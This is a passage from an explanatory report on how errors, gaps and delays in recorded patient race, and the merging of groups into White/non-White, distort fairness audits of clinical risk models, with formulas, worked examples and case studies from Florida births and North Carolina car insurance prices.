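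Default and catch-all values are another source of errors. In *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation*, Magaña López, Bevans and colleagues (2016) compared the race in hospital records with the race that participants in two studies at the National Institutes of Health had reported to researchers. Fifty-five Hispanic participants described themselves as White, but the hospital's records listed only seven Hispanic participants as White. Most of the rest were listed as "other", in which the researchers included "unknown". The two sources hardly differed for non-Hispanic participants. In the Florida study, five children's records were marked "declines to state", although every parent who completed the survey was willing to answer.

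Copying errors appear to matter less. *Accuracy of data entry of patient race/ethnicity/ancestry and preferred spoken language* audited a large outpatient organization in Northern California and found that staff entered patients' written answers into the record with 92% to 97% accuracy.

No study has measured how much each of these routes contributes overall. *Identifying and improving the "ground truth" of race in disparities research* (Owosela, Steinberg and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 55 articles on the quality of race data. Of these, 42 mentioned inaccurate or incomplete recording by staff, 21 limits of the record system, and 14 failure to ask about race. These counts measure how often researchers mention each problem, which may differ from how many errors it causes.

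### Recoding the errors to White and non-White

A binary code changes which of these errors are visible. The table below shows Freed and colleagues' figures for the Michigan system with six race options, recoded in binary form. It excludes children whose race was missing from either source, and it omits Hispanic ethnicity because the system stores that separately.

| | Parent reported White | Parent reported another race | Total |
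|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as White | 906 | 36 | 942 |
| Recorded as another race | 44 | 371 | 415 |
| Total | 950 | 407 | 1,357 |

With the original five groups, the record agreed with the parent for 1,208 children (89%). After recoding to two groups, it agreed for 1,277 (94%), and the number of errors fell from 149 to 80.

The 69 errors that disappeared were all between groups that the binary code merges. They include 38 Black and 13 Asian children whom the hospital had recorded as "other". In the Michigan system with 49 options, the same recoding would hide four Asian children recorded as Black. The remaining errors are between White and non-White, such as the 16 Black children recorded as White. An auditor who sees only the 94% might conclude that this race field is accurate, even though it records only 188 of the 243 Black children in the table as Black.

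Recoding race as White or non-White helps much less when most errors are between White and another category. Ouyang and colleagues found 378,060 mismatches between health records and Census Bureau data. In 252,360 of them, only the health record listed the patient as White, and in 57,980, only the Census Bureau did. These remain errors under the binary code, so the mismatch rate falls only from 8.0% to 6.6%. The Census Bureau's data listed 135,940 of the mismatched patients as Hispanic, and the counts imply that health records listed at least half of them as White.

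### Missing entries

The share of patients with no recorded race varies widely. It was 2% to 10% in the three Michigan children's systems and 19.3% in Ouyang and colleagues' primary care data. In the national COVID-19 database that Cook and colleagues examined, 11.7% of records lacked race or ethnicity.

Counting missing entries takes care because many race fields are filled in without giving a race. For *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues compiled a list of dozens of such entries, including "not set", "unspecified", "do not use", "state prohibited" and the number 9. They also counted a patient's race as missing if the only information was "not Hispanic".

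Ouyang and colleagues used Census Bureau data to find which groups' race was most often missing, which health records alone cannot show. Race was missing for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. An audit that drops patients without a recorded race would therefore exclude Asian patients at about twice the rate of White patients. A nearly complete race field may still be inaccurate, since they found no significant relationship between the share of missing entries and the share of mismatches across the 1,290 practices.

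Excluding patients whose race is unknown can also make records look more accurate than they are. In the study that compared health plan records with birth certificates, the plan had the correct race for 66.4% of children. Excluding children whose race was unknown to the plan raised the figure to 86.7%.

Missing and wrong entries together can greatly distort a comparison between groups. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders than among White patients when race came from health records, and 5.5 points more common when it came from Census Bureau data. Some of the change came from patients whose health records listed no race, which had left them out of the first comparison. Among these patients, 13.0% of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders had diabetes, compared with 7.1% of White patients.

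### Late entries

Many empty race fields get filled in eventually, but often too late for an audit. Gosciak and colleagues studied this delay in the same registry that Ouyang and colleagues used for their health record data. The registry collects data from more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 states. It keeps every update with a timestamp, so the researchers could see which patients had a recorded race on any past date.

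The study included 5,310,700 adults whose race the registry had received by early 2024 and excluded the roughly 11% of patients whose race never arrived. It measured each patient's delay from the first date the registry could have received their race. This was the date when the patient's date of birth first arrived or when the practice first sent any patient's race, whichever came later.

By this definition, race arrived late for more than 73% of patients, with a delay of at least 60 days for over half. The delay includes the time the data took to reach the registry, so a patient may have answered the question at the clinic much earlier. Some practices send their updates, while the registry collects data from others at intervals. The figures therefore measure how long an outside auditor who depends on such a registry would have to wait, rather than how quickly clinics ask.

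Missing data and delays were most common in different groups. White patients were the most likely to have a race recorded in Ouyang and colleagues' data, but Gosciak and colleagues' figures imply that about 75% of White patients had a delay, compared with 73% of Black and 67% of Hispanic patients. Patients with delays were older and sicker and had almost twice as many visits a year. About 27% had high blood pressure, compared with 20% of patients without delays.

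The researchers tested how late race data would affect an assessment by calculating how common six diagnoses and procedures were in each racial group among 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018. Immediately after the quarter ended, only 59% of these patients had a recorded race. The researchers repeated the calculation as more race data arrived but kept the health data the same, so any change in the results came only from adding patients whose race had been missing.

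| Outcome | Average change in a group's rate (percentage points) | Average change in the difference between two groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c test (for diabetes) | 4.78 | 1.34 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| High blood pressure | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Almost all the rates rose, because the patients who joined late were sicker and saw doctors more often. When two groups' rates rise by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, which is why the last column has smaller numbers. But the rate of high blood pressure rose by 2.09 points for Black patients and only 0.54 for Hispanic patients, which changed the difference between them by 1.55 points. The electrocardiogram rate rose by 5.00 points for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 1.07 for American Indians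 and Alaska Natives. After three years, almost everyone had a recorded race, and the average error in a group's rate was below 0.1 points.

The distortions were often larger in smaller areas. An early assessment in Arkansas would have shown almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a difference of more than five points. Within individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. Gosciak and colleagues warn that a provider could, deliberately or not, get a better audit result because of such delays. They measured diagnoses and procedures, not the errors of a clinical model, but an audit that leaves out the same patients would also test the model on a healthier group than the one it is used for.

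The study could not determine why the data arrived late. Reluctance to answer did not seem to be a major cause, because patients whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a known race were about as likely to be White as other patients. Some delays may have occurred because nobody completed the registration at the first visit. When the researchers ignored each patient's first timestamp, the share of patients with a delay fell by about 20 percentage points, to about half. Delays also varied considerably between brands of record software.

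Estimating the missing values helped only partly. The researchers used a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address, and added the first name. This reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six outcomes, but significantly improved estimates of the differences between groups for only three: diabetes, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests.

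## How recording errors change a measured gap

A wrong race label moves a patient's result from one row of the audit to another, so each row's error rate combines the rates of different groups. If the mislabeled patients are typical of their true group, the measured gap narrows by an amount that depends only on the accuracy of the label. If the model is more or less accurate for mislabeled patients than for the rest of their group, the measured gap can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

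### Errors unrelated to the model's predictions

In the simplest case, every patient is either Black or non-Black, and the record has the same two values. The FNR counts only patients with the condition, so the calculation ignores everyone else. It uses four quantities:

- f1 is the model's FNR for Black patients.
- f0 is its FNR for non-Black patients.
- p1 is the label predictive value of "Black", meaning the share of patients recorded as Black who are Black.
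- p0 is the label predictive value of "non-Black".

The calculation also assumes that recording errors are non-differential, meaning that within each true group they are unrelated to the patient's outcome and the model's prediction. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) express this as conditional independence. Among patients with the same outcome and true group, the recorded group is independent of the prediction. For the FNR, this means the model misses the same share of sick Black patients whether or not their records list them as Black, and the same holds for sick non-Black patients.

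Under this assumption, a share p1 of the patients recorded as Black have an FNR of f1, and the rest have an FNR of f0. The same reasoning applies to the other row:

Measured FNR, recorded as Black = p1 × f1 + (1 − p1) × f0

Measured FNR, recorded as non-Black = p0 × f0 + (1 − p0) × f1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the measured gap:

Measured gap = (p1 + p0 − 1) × (f1 − f0)

The term in the first brackets is the attenuation factor. It equals 1 when every label is correct and falls as either label becomes less reliable. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove the same result in different notation in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*. They point out that when the factor reaches zero, both recorded groups contain the same mix of people, which is equivalent to having no race data. The factor is negative only if the labels are worse than random, and swapping them would then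 make it positive.

Non-differential error therefore makes a model look fairer than it is. This matters most when an audit sets a maximum allowed gap. Lamy and colleagues showed that to keep a model's true gap below a chosen limit, the gap between recorded groups must stay below that limit multiplied by the attenuation factor. If an auditor allows a 5-point gap between recorded groups, the true gap can be larger than 5 points.

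The formula also works for the other rates in an audit if the auditor calculates p1 and p0 among the patients each rate covers. These are patients without the condition for the FPR, all patients for the selection rate, and patients the model flags for the positive predictive value. For the positive predictive value, the error must be unrelated to whether the flagged patients have the condition. The formula does not work for the AUROC, because the AUROC compares pairs of patients. When a recorded group contains errors, some pairs have one patient from each true group, and their ranking depends on how the model scores one group relative to the other.

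### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 patients have a disease and 2,000 of them are Black. The model misses 30% of the Black patients and 20% of the other 8,000, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the recorded label "Black" has a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 98.8%, the values Hudson and colleagues report for it in the survey of smokers.

| | Truly Black | Truly non-Black | Total | Missed by the model | Measured FNR |
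|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as Black | 1,418 | 96 | 1,514 | 445 | 29.4% |
| Recorded as non-Black | 582 | 7,904 | 8,486 | 1,755 | 20.7% |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 22.0% |

The label predictive values are 1,418 / 1,514 = 93.7% and 7,904 / 8,486 = 93.1%. The attenuation factor is 0.937 + 0.931 − 1 = 0.868, which reduces the 10-point gap to a measured gap of 8.7 points.

The measured gap shrinks only modestly, even though the label is wrong for almost three in ten Black patients. The 582 Black patients mislabeled as non-Black make up only 7% of the non-Black row, so they raise its FNR by less than a percentage point. The 96 non-Black patients in the Black row have a similarly small effect.

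The loss depends on the group's size as well as the label's quality. The table below uses a label sensitivity of 70%, the same specificity and the same true gap of 10 points.

| Group's share of patients with the disease | Predictive value of the group's label (p1) | Predictive value of the other label (p0) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.3% | 76.7% | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 8.7 points |
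| 5% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 7.4 points |
| 1% | 37.1% | 99.7% | 3.7 points |

When the group is half of all patients, the measured gap shrinks mostly because some members are recorded outside the group, but when the group is 1% of patients, the gap shrinks because non-members are recorded in it. In the 1% case, 100 of the 10,000 patients belong to the group, and the record labels 70 of them correctly. It also gives the group's label to 1.2% of the other 9,900, which is 119 people. Only 37% of the patients recorded in the group belong to it, so the measured FNR is 23.7% instead of 30%. If the audit's limit is 5 points, the model would pass even with a true gap of 13 points.

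For a group this small, removing people wrongly labeled as members makes the measured gap much more accurate than finding missed members does. If the hospital labeled all 100 members correctly but still mislabeled 1.2% of everyone else as members, the measured gap would rise only to 4.6 points. If it removed everyone wrongly included but still missed 30 members, the measured gap would be almost exactly 10 points.

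The predictive value also has to come from patients with the disease, where it may differ from the value among all patients. Suppose the disease is twice as common in a group that makes up 1% of all patients. The group then makes up about 2% of patients with the disease, and the predictive value of its label rises from 37% among all patients to 54% among those with the disease. An auditor who used 37% would overestimate how much the FNR gap had shrunk.

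Chance is the other source of error in small groups. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, compared chance error with the bias from wrong labels in simulations with samples of 1,000 to 10,000. A larger sample reduced chance error but left the bias unchanged. Chance error was larger in most of their scenarios, and they expect the same for very small groups. In the 1% example above, the two are about equal. The 95% margin of error on the measured 23.7% is about 6 points, and wrong labels have lowered the figure by 6.3. With ten times as many patients, the margin would fall to about 2 points, but the measured figure would still be 6.3 points too low on average.

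### Errors related to the model's predictions

Recording error is differential if it is related to the outcome or the prediction within a true group. Suppose the model misses only 10% of the 582 Black patients recorded as non-Black. If the overall FNR among Black patients is still 30%, the model must miss 38.2% of the other 1,418. The measured gap is then 17.7 points, although the true gap is still 10.

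| FNR of the 582 Black patients recorded as non-Black | FNR of the 1,418 recorded as Black | Measured FNR, recorded as Black | Measured FNR, recorded as non-Black | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2% | 37.0% | 19.3% | 17.7 points |
| 30% | 30.0% | 29.4% | 20.7% | 8.7 points |
| 50% | 21.8% | 21.7% | 22.1% | −0.4 points |

All three rows have the same number of patients, the same true error rates and the same label sensitivity and specificity. In the last row the measured gap disappears, so an auditor would conclude that the model works equally well for Black and non-Black patients.

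Wastvedt and colleagues derived a formula for this bias for audits that use estimated probabilities of race, but it also works for a yes-or-no label. The bias in a group's measured FNR depends on how accurate the label is among the sick patients the model misses, compared with those it catches. In the 10% scenario, the record has the wrong label for 58 of the 600 sick Black patients the model misses and 524 of the 1,400 it catches. The Black row therefore omits more than a third of the model's successes but only about a tenth of its failures, which makes the model look worse for Black patients than it is.

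Even a weak association between recording errors and the model's predictions can noticeably change the measured gap. In this example, each point by which the FNR of the 582 patients falls below 30% adds about 0.45 points to the measured gap. If their FNR were 27%, this increase would cancel the attenuation, and the measured gap would match the true gap by coincidence. The measured gap could range from 22.3 points if the model missed none of the 582 patients to −23.0 points if it missed all of them.

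In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved, without assuming that errors are non-differential, a limit on how misleading such an audit can be. Suppose a model flags the same share of every recorded group, and a group is the same size in the record as in reality. The share flagged in the true group can then differ from the overall share by at most the proportion of the group's members who are mislabeled. This limit is little help when 29% of a group's members are mislabeled, because a model that appears perfectly fair could still have a difference of 29 percentage points.

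### Why errors and predictions might be linked

Patients who have more contact with the hospital may be more likely to have their race recorded correctly and less likely to be missed by a model. In *Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records*, which covered 325,810 children in Southern California, each additional hospital stay multiplied the odds that the plan had the correct race by 1.32, and each emergency visit by 1.09. The study counted a missing race as incorrect. Staff had more chances to fill in or correct the field for children who came back. A model that relies on past diagnoses and test results also has more data on such patients. If it misses fewer of them, the mislabeled patients will have a higher FNR than the rest of their group, as in the last row of the table above. But the study did not test a model, and it found no relationship between correct race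 and years of insurance coverage, so the number of hospital stays may matter more than the length of membership.

The outcome itself can affect the record. In the same study, the odds of a correctly recorded race for stillborn children were about 1/200 of those for other children, probably because there was no later visit at which to enter it. This link does not by itself invalidate the FNR formula, because an auditor can calculate the label predictive values among patients who had the outcome, but values from the whole patient population would be badly wrong.

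A language barrier may also cause both errors in recorded race and errors in a model's predictions. *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record* found that one fifth of the patients who took its survey in Spanish were recorded as English speakers. A clerk who doesn't share a language with a patient may guess the patient's race. If the hospital also provides no interpreter, the clinician may record fewer symptoms, and a model that uses those notes may miss the disease.

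Insurance could have a similar effect. A hospital might copy race from an insurer's file for some patients and ask others directly, so the label's accuracy would depend on the type of coverage. Wastvedt and colleagues note that race data held by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, may come from a third party or from a question with too few options. Coverage also affects which tests a patient has had, and so what information the model receives.

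Some links between mislabeling and model error would make the gap look larger. If patients arrive by ambulance and can't speak, a clerk has to guess their race or leave it blank. These patients are often so ill that a model detects their condition easily. The mislabeled patients would then have a low false negative rate, as in the 10% scenario.

Binary coding can also turn errors that are non-differential within each original group into differential error. Suppose a model misses 40% of 1,000 sick Black patients, 20% of 1,000 sick Hispanic patients, and 20% of 8,000 sick White patients. The FNR for all non-White patients is 30%, so the true White/non-White gap is 10 points. If the hospital records every Black patient correctly but lists 400 randomly chosen Hispanic patients as White, the non-White group loses patients only from its lower-FNR subgroup. Its measured FNR rises to 32.5%, and the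 gap grows to 12.5 points. The two-group formula predicts a smaller gap because it treats mislabeled non-White patients as typical of all non-White patients.

A similar problem can arise when the audit reports each group separately. If the model misses 20% of both Black and White patients but 40% of Hispanic patients, and one tenth of the patients recorded as White are actually Hispanic, the measured FNR for White patients is 22%. The audit then shows a 2-point gap between White and Black patients that does not exist. This pattern is realistic because Ouyang and colleagues found that health records often list Hispanic patients as White.

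Sometimes an auditor can argue that a link is unlikely. Wastvedt and colleagues used Medicare data to audit their own version of SCORE, a tool for identifying women who may have osteoporosis. They estimated each patient's race with BISG and a related method that also uses first names. They saw no reason why a woman whose name is unusual for her group, or who lives among people of other races, would also have an unusual age, weight or medical history among women with osteoporosis. Their argument is plausible for names but less so for addresses, because where people live can affect their weight and access to care.

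The researchers calculated the results under both assumptions for four groups in a test sample of 100,000, and varied how far the average estimated probabilities were from each group's true share. When the errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes, some differences in the false positive rate between groups remained visible even if the probabilities were far off. When the errors were as closely related to the model's mistakes as possible and the probabilities were off by 20%, the plausible ranges of the false positive rate overlapped for all four groups. The researchers consider an error of 20% extremely high for this method.

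### Complications of childbirth in Florida

In *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, Reid, Obure and colleagues (2023) tested how recording errors change rates of severe maternal morbidity (life-threatening complications of childbirth, such as kidney failure). They did not test a prediction model, but recording errors blend complication rates across groups just as they blend a model's error rates.

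The researchers linked hospital records to birth certificates for births in Florida from 2016 to 2019 and treated the mother's race on the certificate as correct. They excluded 13,743 births to multiracial mothers because the hospital records had no category for them. Multiracial patients usually have the least accurate records, so the results probably understate the errors. The statewide analysis covered 727,079 births at 106 hospitals. Except for the Hispanic group, all groups in the table are non-Hispanic.

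| Group | Births, by certificate | Label sensitivity | Label predictive value | Complication rate, by certificate | Complication rate, by hospital record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 321,677 | 90.7% | 89.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Black | 163,591 | 91.8% | 95.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 207,817 | 80.8% | 91.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 23,382 | 57.3% | 85.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
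| American Indian or Alaska Native | 805 | 28.2% | 25.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The errors made little difference for the four largest groups. The hospital records correctly labeled only 57% of Asian and Pacific Islander mothers, but their complication rate hardly changed because the records showed 33% fewer births in this group than the certificates did and 35% fewer complications. Non-differential error would produce this pattern in a group with a fairly high label predictive value.

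Black mothers had the highest rate of any of these groups and White mothers had one of the lowest, so non-differential errors should have narrowed the gap between them. Instead, it grew from 1.01 to 1.05 percentage points. The change is tiny and may be due to chance, but it shows that an auditor cannot assume that errors always make disparities look smaller.

The result for American Indian and Alaska Native mothers was much worse. Their rate was 1.2% according to the certificates, the same as for White mothers, but 2.2% according to the hospital records. Although the label had a specificity of 99.9%, three quarters of the mothers who had it belonged to other groups. Blending alone could explain part of the increase, because most other groups had higher rates. But even if all the mislabeled mothers had been Black, the formula would predict a rate of about 2.0%. The remaining difference could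 easily be chance, since the two rates come from only 10 and 20 cases. (Reid and colleagues say at one point that hospital records greatly underestimate this group's rate, but their own figures show an overestimate.)

Label accuracy also varied widely between hospitals, which the statewide averages do not show. Reid and colleagues calculated it at 97 hospitals with at least 20 births in each of the four largest groups. The median sensitivity was 73.6% for Hispanic mothers, but a quarter of the hospitals were below 57.7% and a quarter were above 85.7%. For Asian and Pacific Islander mothers, the median was 55.5%.

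They then compared complication rates at 39 hospitals that had at least 10 cases each among White, Black and Hispanic mothers. Using hospital records changed the rates in all three groups. The changes varied most for Hispanic mothers, whose rates were more often too low than too high. Some of this variation must come from small numbers, because moving one case out of a group of 10 changes the count by 10%. Still, most clinical models run in particular hospitals, and an auditor there cannot rely on a statewide estimate of label accuracy.

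### Car insurance prices in North Carolina

The clearest demonstration that recording errors can enlarge a gap comes from a study of prices rather than patients, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). They selected 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes from North Carolina's voter register, which contains self-reported race. They then estimated each voter's race with an extension of BISG that adds first names, and assigned each voter to the most likely group.

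The researchers then matched the voters with average monthly car insurance prices for a driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. Everyone was assumed to have the same car, credit and driving record, so prices differed only by age, gender and location.

Of the voters labeled "White", 86% reported being White, and of those labeled "Black", 74% reported being Black. To isolate the effect of mislabeled voters blending the groups, the researchers replaced each voter's price with the average for their self-reported group, then compared these averages across the estimated groups. This made the errors non-differential, meaning they were unrelated to price within each self-reported group. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the original prices.

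| Group | Extra monthly price compared with White voters, self-reported race | Blending alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Blending reduced every gap, as the formula predicts. For example, 26% of the voters labeled Black belonged to other groups, most of them White. When group averages replace actual prices, the average for voters labeled Black is $2.08 above that of truly White voters. About 11% of the voters labeled White were actually Black, which helped raise the average for that label by $0.37. Subtracting $0.37 from $2.08 gives the $1.71 gap in the table.

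With the original prices, the measured Black–White gap was $3.42, 29% larger than the true gap. The same method also overstated the gap for "Other" but understated the Asian and Hispanic gaps.

Xin and colleagues attribute the increases to location, which affects both the price and the estimate of race. Their method is more likely to label a person Black in a mostly Black area and White in a mostly White one. A White voter labeled Black may therefore pay the prices of a mostly Black area, and the reverse may hold for a Black voter labeled White. Because these errors group people by where they live, the price gap between the estimated groups can be larger than the gap between the true groups.

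To test this, the researchers compared errors and prices across the 100 ZIP codes. The errors varied with an area's racial makeup, and were still related to prices after the researchers adjusted for racial makeup and for local income, poverty and unemployment. This supports the general claim that the errors were differential. It is weaker evidence for the exact mechanism, because the analysis used the net difference between true and estimated counts in each ZIP code, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in that difference.

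Adjusting the prices for age, gender and the same local economic conditions did not remove the error either. The Black–White gap fell to $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with estimated race, so using estimated race still overstated the gap by about 30%. The Asian gap was $1.18 with both.

Awasthi and colleagues had suggested that errors would plausibly be non-differential if an auditor guessed race from surnames and a model predicted creditworthiness from income. Using addresses as well to guess race weakens that argument whenever location also affects the outcome or the model's prediction. The insurance data are an extreme case because location determined so much of the price. A hospital clerk who guesses a patient's race from appearance would make different errors, so the 29% figure does not apply to health records. A clinical audit that fills in missing race from names and addresses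 could still have the same problem, especially if the model uses neighborhood poverty or distance to the hospital to predict risk.

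## How merging groups hides or invents gaps

Even when a hospital has recorded every patient's race correctly, an auditor who merges several groups under one label can get a misleading gap. This is because the merged group's error rate depends both on how well the model works for each group and on how many patients each group contributes.

### A merged rate is a weighted average

The FNR of a merged group is the average of its members' FNRs, weighted by their numbers of patients with the condition. For a non-White group made up of Black, Asian and other patients:

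Merged FNR = wB × fB + wA × fA + wO × fO

Each f is one group's FNR, and each w is that group's share of the non-White patients with the condition, so the weights add up to 1.

In the example below, the model misses 20% of White patients with a disease. The non-White group has 1,000 patients with the disease.

| Group | Patients with the disease | Missed by the model | FNR | Gap from White patients |
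|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 500 | 150 | 30% | +10 points |
| Asian | 300 | 30 | 10% | −10 points |
| Other | 200 | 30 | 15% | −5 points |
| All non-White | 1,000 | 210 | 21% | +1 point |

The model misses Black patients three times as often as Asian patients, but a White/non-White audit would report a gap of only 1 point, which most readers would take to mean that the model works about equally well for everyone. The merged gap is a weighted average of the three separate gaps (0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 1), so the worse results for Black patients almost cancel out against the better results for the other two non-White groups.

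A group's weight can be larger or smaller than its share of the hospital's patients. If a group makes up 20% of non-White patients but has the disease twice as often as the rest, it has a third of the weight in the merged FNR. The other merged rates are also averages of the groups' rates, weighted by the number of patients in each group that the rate covers. Positive predictive value covers the patients the model flags, so its weights may change if the hospital lowers the threshold and the model flags more patients.

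A merged FNR always lies between the lowest and highest FNRs of its members. A merged gap of 10 points therefore means at least one group has a gap of 10 points or more. A merged gap near zero is much less informative, especially about small groups. The model could miss every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the non-White patients with the disease, and the merged FNR would still be 21% if the model missed about 17% of the others.

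Merging can hide poor calibration in the same way. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 1,000 Black and 1,000 Asian patients, and the disease then develops in 300 of the Black patients and 100 of the Asian patients. In the merged group, 400 of 2,000 patients have the disease, or 20%. The model looks perfectly calibrated, although it underestimates the risk for Black patients by a third and doubles it for Asian patients.

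*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, lists three explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: there is none, the audit used the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. Merging groups is an example of the second, so collecting more data will not help.

The same arithmetic applies to a label like "Black", which combines men and women, and young and old patients, for whom a model may perform differently. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) therefore evaluated predictions of death in intensive care both for single characteristics and for groups defined by three characteristics at once. They warn that conclusions about fairness can depend strongly on the choice of grouping, and that estimates for the narrower groups may be less reliable. An auditor has to stop subdividing at some point, but a White/non-White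 split merges groups that are already recorded separately.

### Two hospitals with the same model

Suppose a second hospital uses the same model, with the same FNR in each group as at the first hospital. The two hospitals differ only in the mix of racial groups among non-White patients with the disease.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Black (FNR 30%) | 50% | 20% |
| Asian (FNR 10%) | 30% | 70% |
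| Other (FNR 15%) | 20% | 10% |
| Merged non-White FNR | 21% | 14.5% |
| Gap from White patients (FNR 20%) | +1 point | −5.5 points |

Hospital A appears to have a slight gap against non-White patients, and Hospital B a larger one in their favor. A regulator who ranked the two hospitals by this gap might look for a better procedure at Hospital B and find none. If the regulator allowed a gap of up to 5 points in either direction, Hospital A would pass and Hospital B would fail, although a Black patient with the disease has the same 30% chance of being missed at both.

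Other binary codes give different results for the same patients. The table below assumes that each hospital also has 1,000 White patients with the disease.

| Comparison | Gap at Hospital A | Gap at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | 10 points | 10 points |
| Non-White minus White | 1 point | −5.5 points |
| Black minus non-Black | 12.7 points | 14.2 points |

The Black/White gap stays the same because neither group is merged. The Black/non-Black gap is larger than 10 points because the comparison group includes Asian and other patients, for whom the model works better than for White patients. The Black/non-Black gap also grows at Hospital B, which has more Asian patients.

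Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If a hospital's mix changed from that of Hospital A to that of Hospital B over ten years, its non-White FNR would fall by 6.5 points without any improvement in the model. The merged figure can even improve while the model gets worse for every group:

| Group | Share, first year | FNR, first year | Share, last year | FNR, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
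| Black | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Asian | 30% | 10% | 70% | 12% |
| Other | 20% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| All non-White | 100% | 21% | 100% | 18.4% |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. An auditor can avoid it by applying the same mix of groups to both years. With the first year's mix, the last year's merged FNR would be 27.6%, which shows that the model has become worse. But the auditor must have each group's FNR to calculate this, and could publish those figures instead. A fixed mix makes the two years comparable but still hides any differences between the merged groups.

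The mix of patients in each group can change even if the hospital's patients stay the same. When a hospital adopts the 2024 federal categories, some patients it used to count as White will appear under Middle Eastern or North African. An analyst who codes every category except White as non-White will then move them into the merged group, which may immediately change both groups' FNRs.

### Merging combined with recording error

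In the examples so far, merging hid gaps between groups, but the merged FNRs were correct. Recording errors can enlarge a White/non-White gap, as the previous section showed, and they can also make one appear where none exists.

Suppose 1,000 White, 500 Black and 500 Asian patients have a disease, and the model misses 20%, 30% and 10% of them, respectively. It misses 200 of the 1,000 non-White patients, or 20%, so the true White/non-White gap is zero. The hospital wrongly records 5% of the Black patients and 25% of the Asian patients as White. These errors are non-differential within each group, meaning the model misses 30% of Black patients and 10% of Asian patients whether or not their race is recorded correctly. The table gives average counts, so some include half a patient.

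| True group | Recorded as White | Of these, missed | Recorded as non-White | Of these, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 25 | 7.5 | 475 | 142.5 |
| Asian | 125 | 12.5 | 375 | 37.5 |
| Total | 1,150 | 220 | 850 | 180 |
| Measured FNR | | 19.1% | | 21.2% |

The audit reports a gap of about 2 points against non-White patients. The attenuation factor from the previous section cannot explain this gap, because multiplying a true gap of zero by any factor gives zero.

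The gap appears because five in six of the 150 non-White patients recorded as White by mistake are Asian, and the model misses Asian patients less often. It misses 20 of the 150, or 13.3%, compared with 20% of all non-White patients. Moving these patients to the White row therefore raises the miss rate in the non-White row.

The hospital correctly labels 90% of the non-White patients whom the model misses, but only 84% of those it detects. The labeling errors are therefore differential, even though registration staff didn't know the model's predictions. Label accuracy is related to the prediction only because both differ between Black and Asian patients.

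Errors that are non-differential within each granular group usually become differential after merging if the groups differ both in how often the hospital misrecords their patients and in how often the model misses them. If either rate is the same across the merged groups, the errors stay non-differential. With three or more groups, the differences can also cancel out by coincidence.

The direction of the false gap depends on which group has the worse records:

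| Black patients recorded as White | Asian patients recorded as White | Measured FNR, White | Measured FNR, non-White | Gap (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 19.1% | 21.2% | +2 points |
| 15% | 15% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 25% | 5% | 20.9% | 18.8% | −2 points |
| 0% | 50% | 18.0% | 23.3% | +5 points |

The label "non-White" has the same sensitivity (85%) and specificity (100%) in each of the first three rows. An auditor who checked the records only in binary form would therefore find them equally accurate, and could not predict whether the measured gap would be too high, too low or correct. In the last row, a model with no true White/non-White gap would fail an audit with a 5-point limit.

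The audit would reach that failure by accident, even though the model does miss more Black patients than White patients. In the third row, an accident in the opposite direction makes the model appear to favor non-White patients.

Separate rows for each group would make the same records much more useful. With the original errors, the measured FNR would be 30% for Black patients, 10% for Asian patients and 19.1% for White patients. The Black–White gap would be slightly off, at 10.9 points instead of the true 10, as would the Asian–White gap, at −9.1 points instead of −10. A reader would still see that the model misses the largest share of cases among Black patients.

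The size of this effect depends on how much a hospital's errors in recording race vary between groups. The Florida hospitals that Reid and colleagues studied labeled Black mothers far more accurately than Asian and Pacific Islander mothers. But that comparison also counts cases where a hospital recorded a mother in the wrong non-White group, which are not errors under a White/non-White code, so it does not show how many mothers in each group the hospitals recorded as White.

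### The same problem in epidemiology

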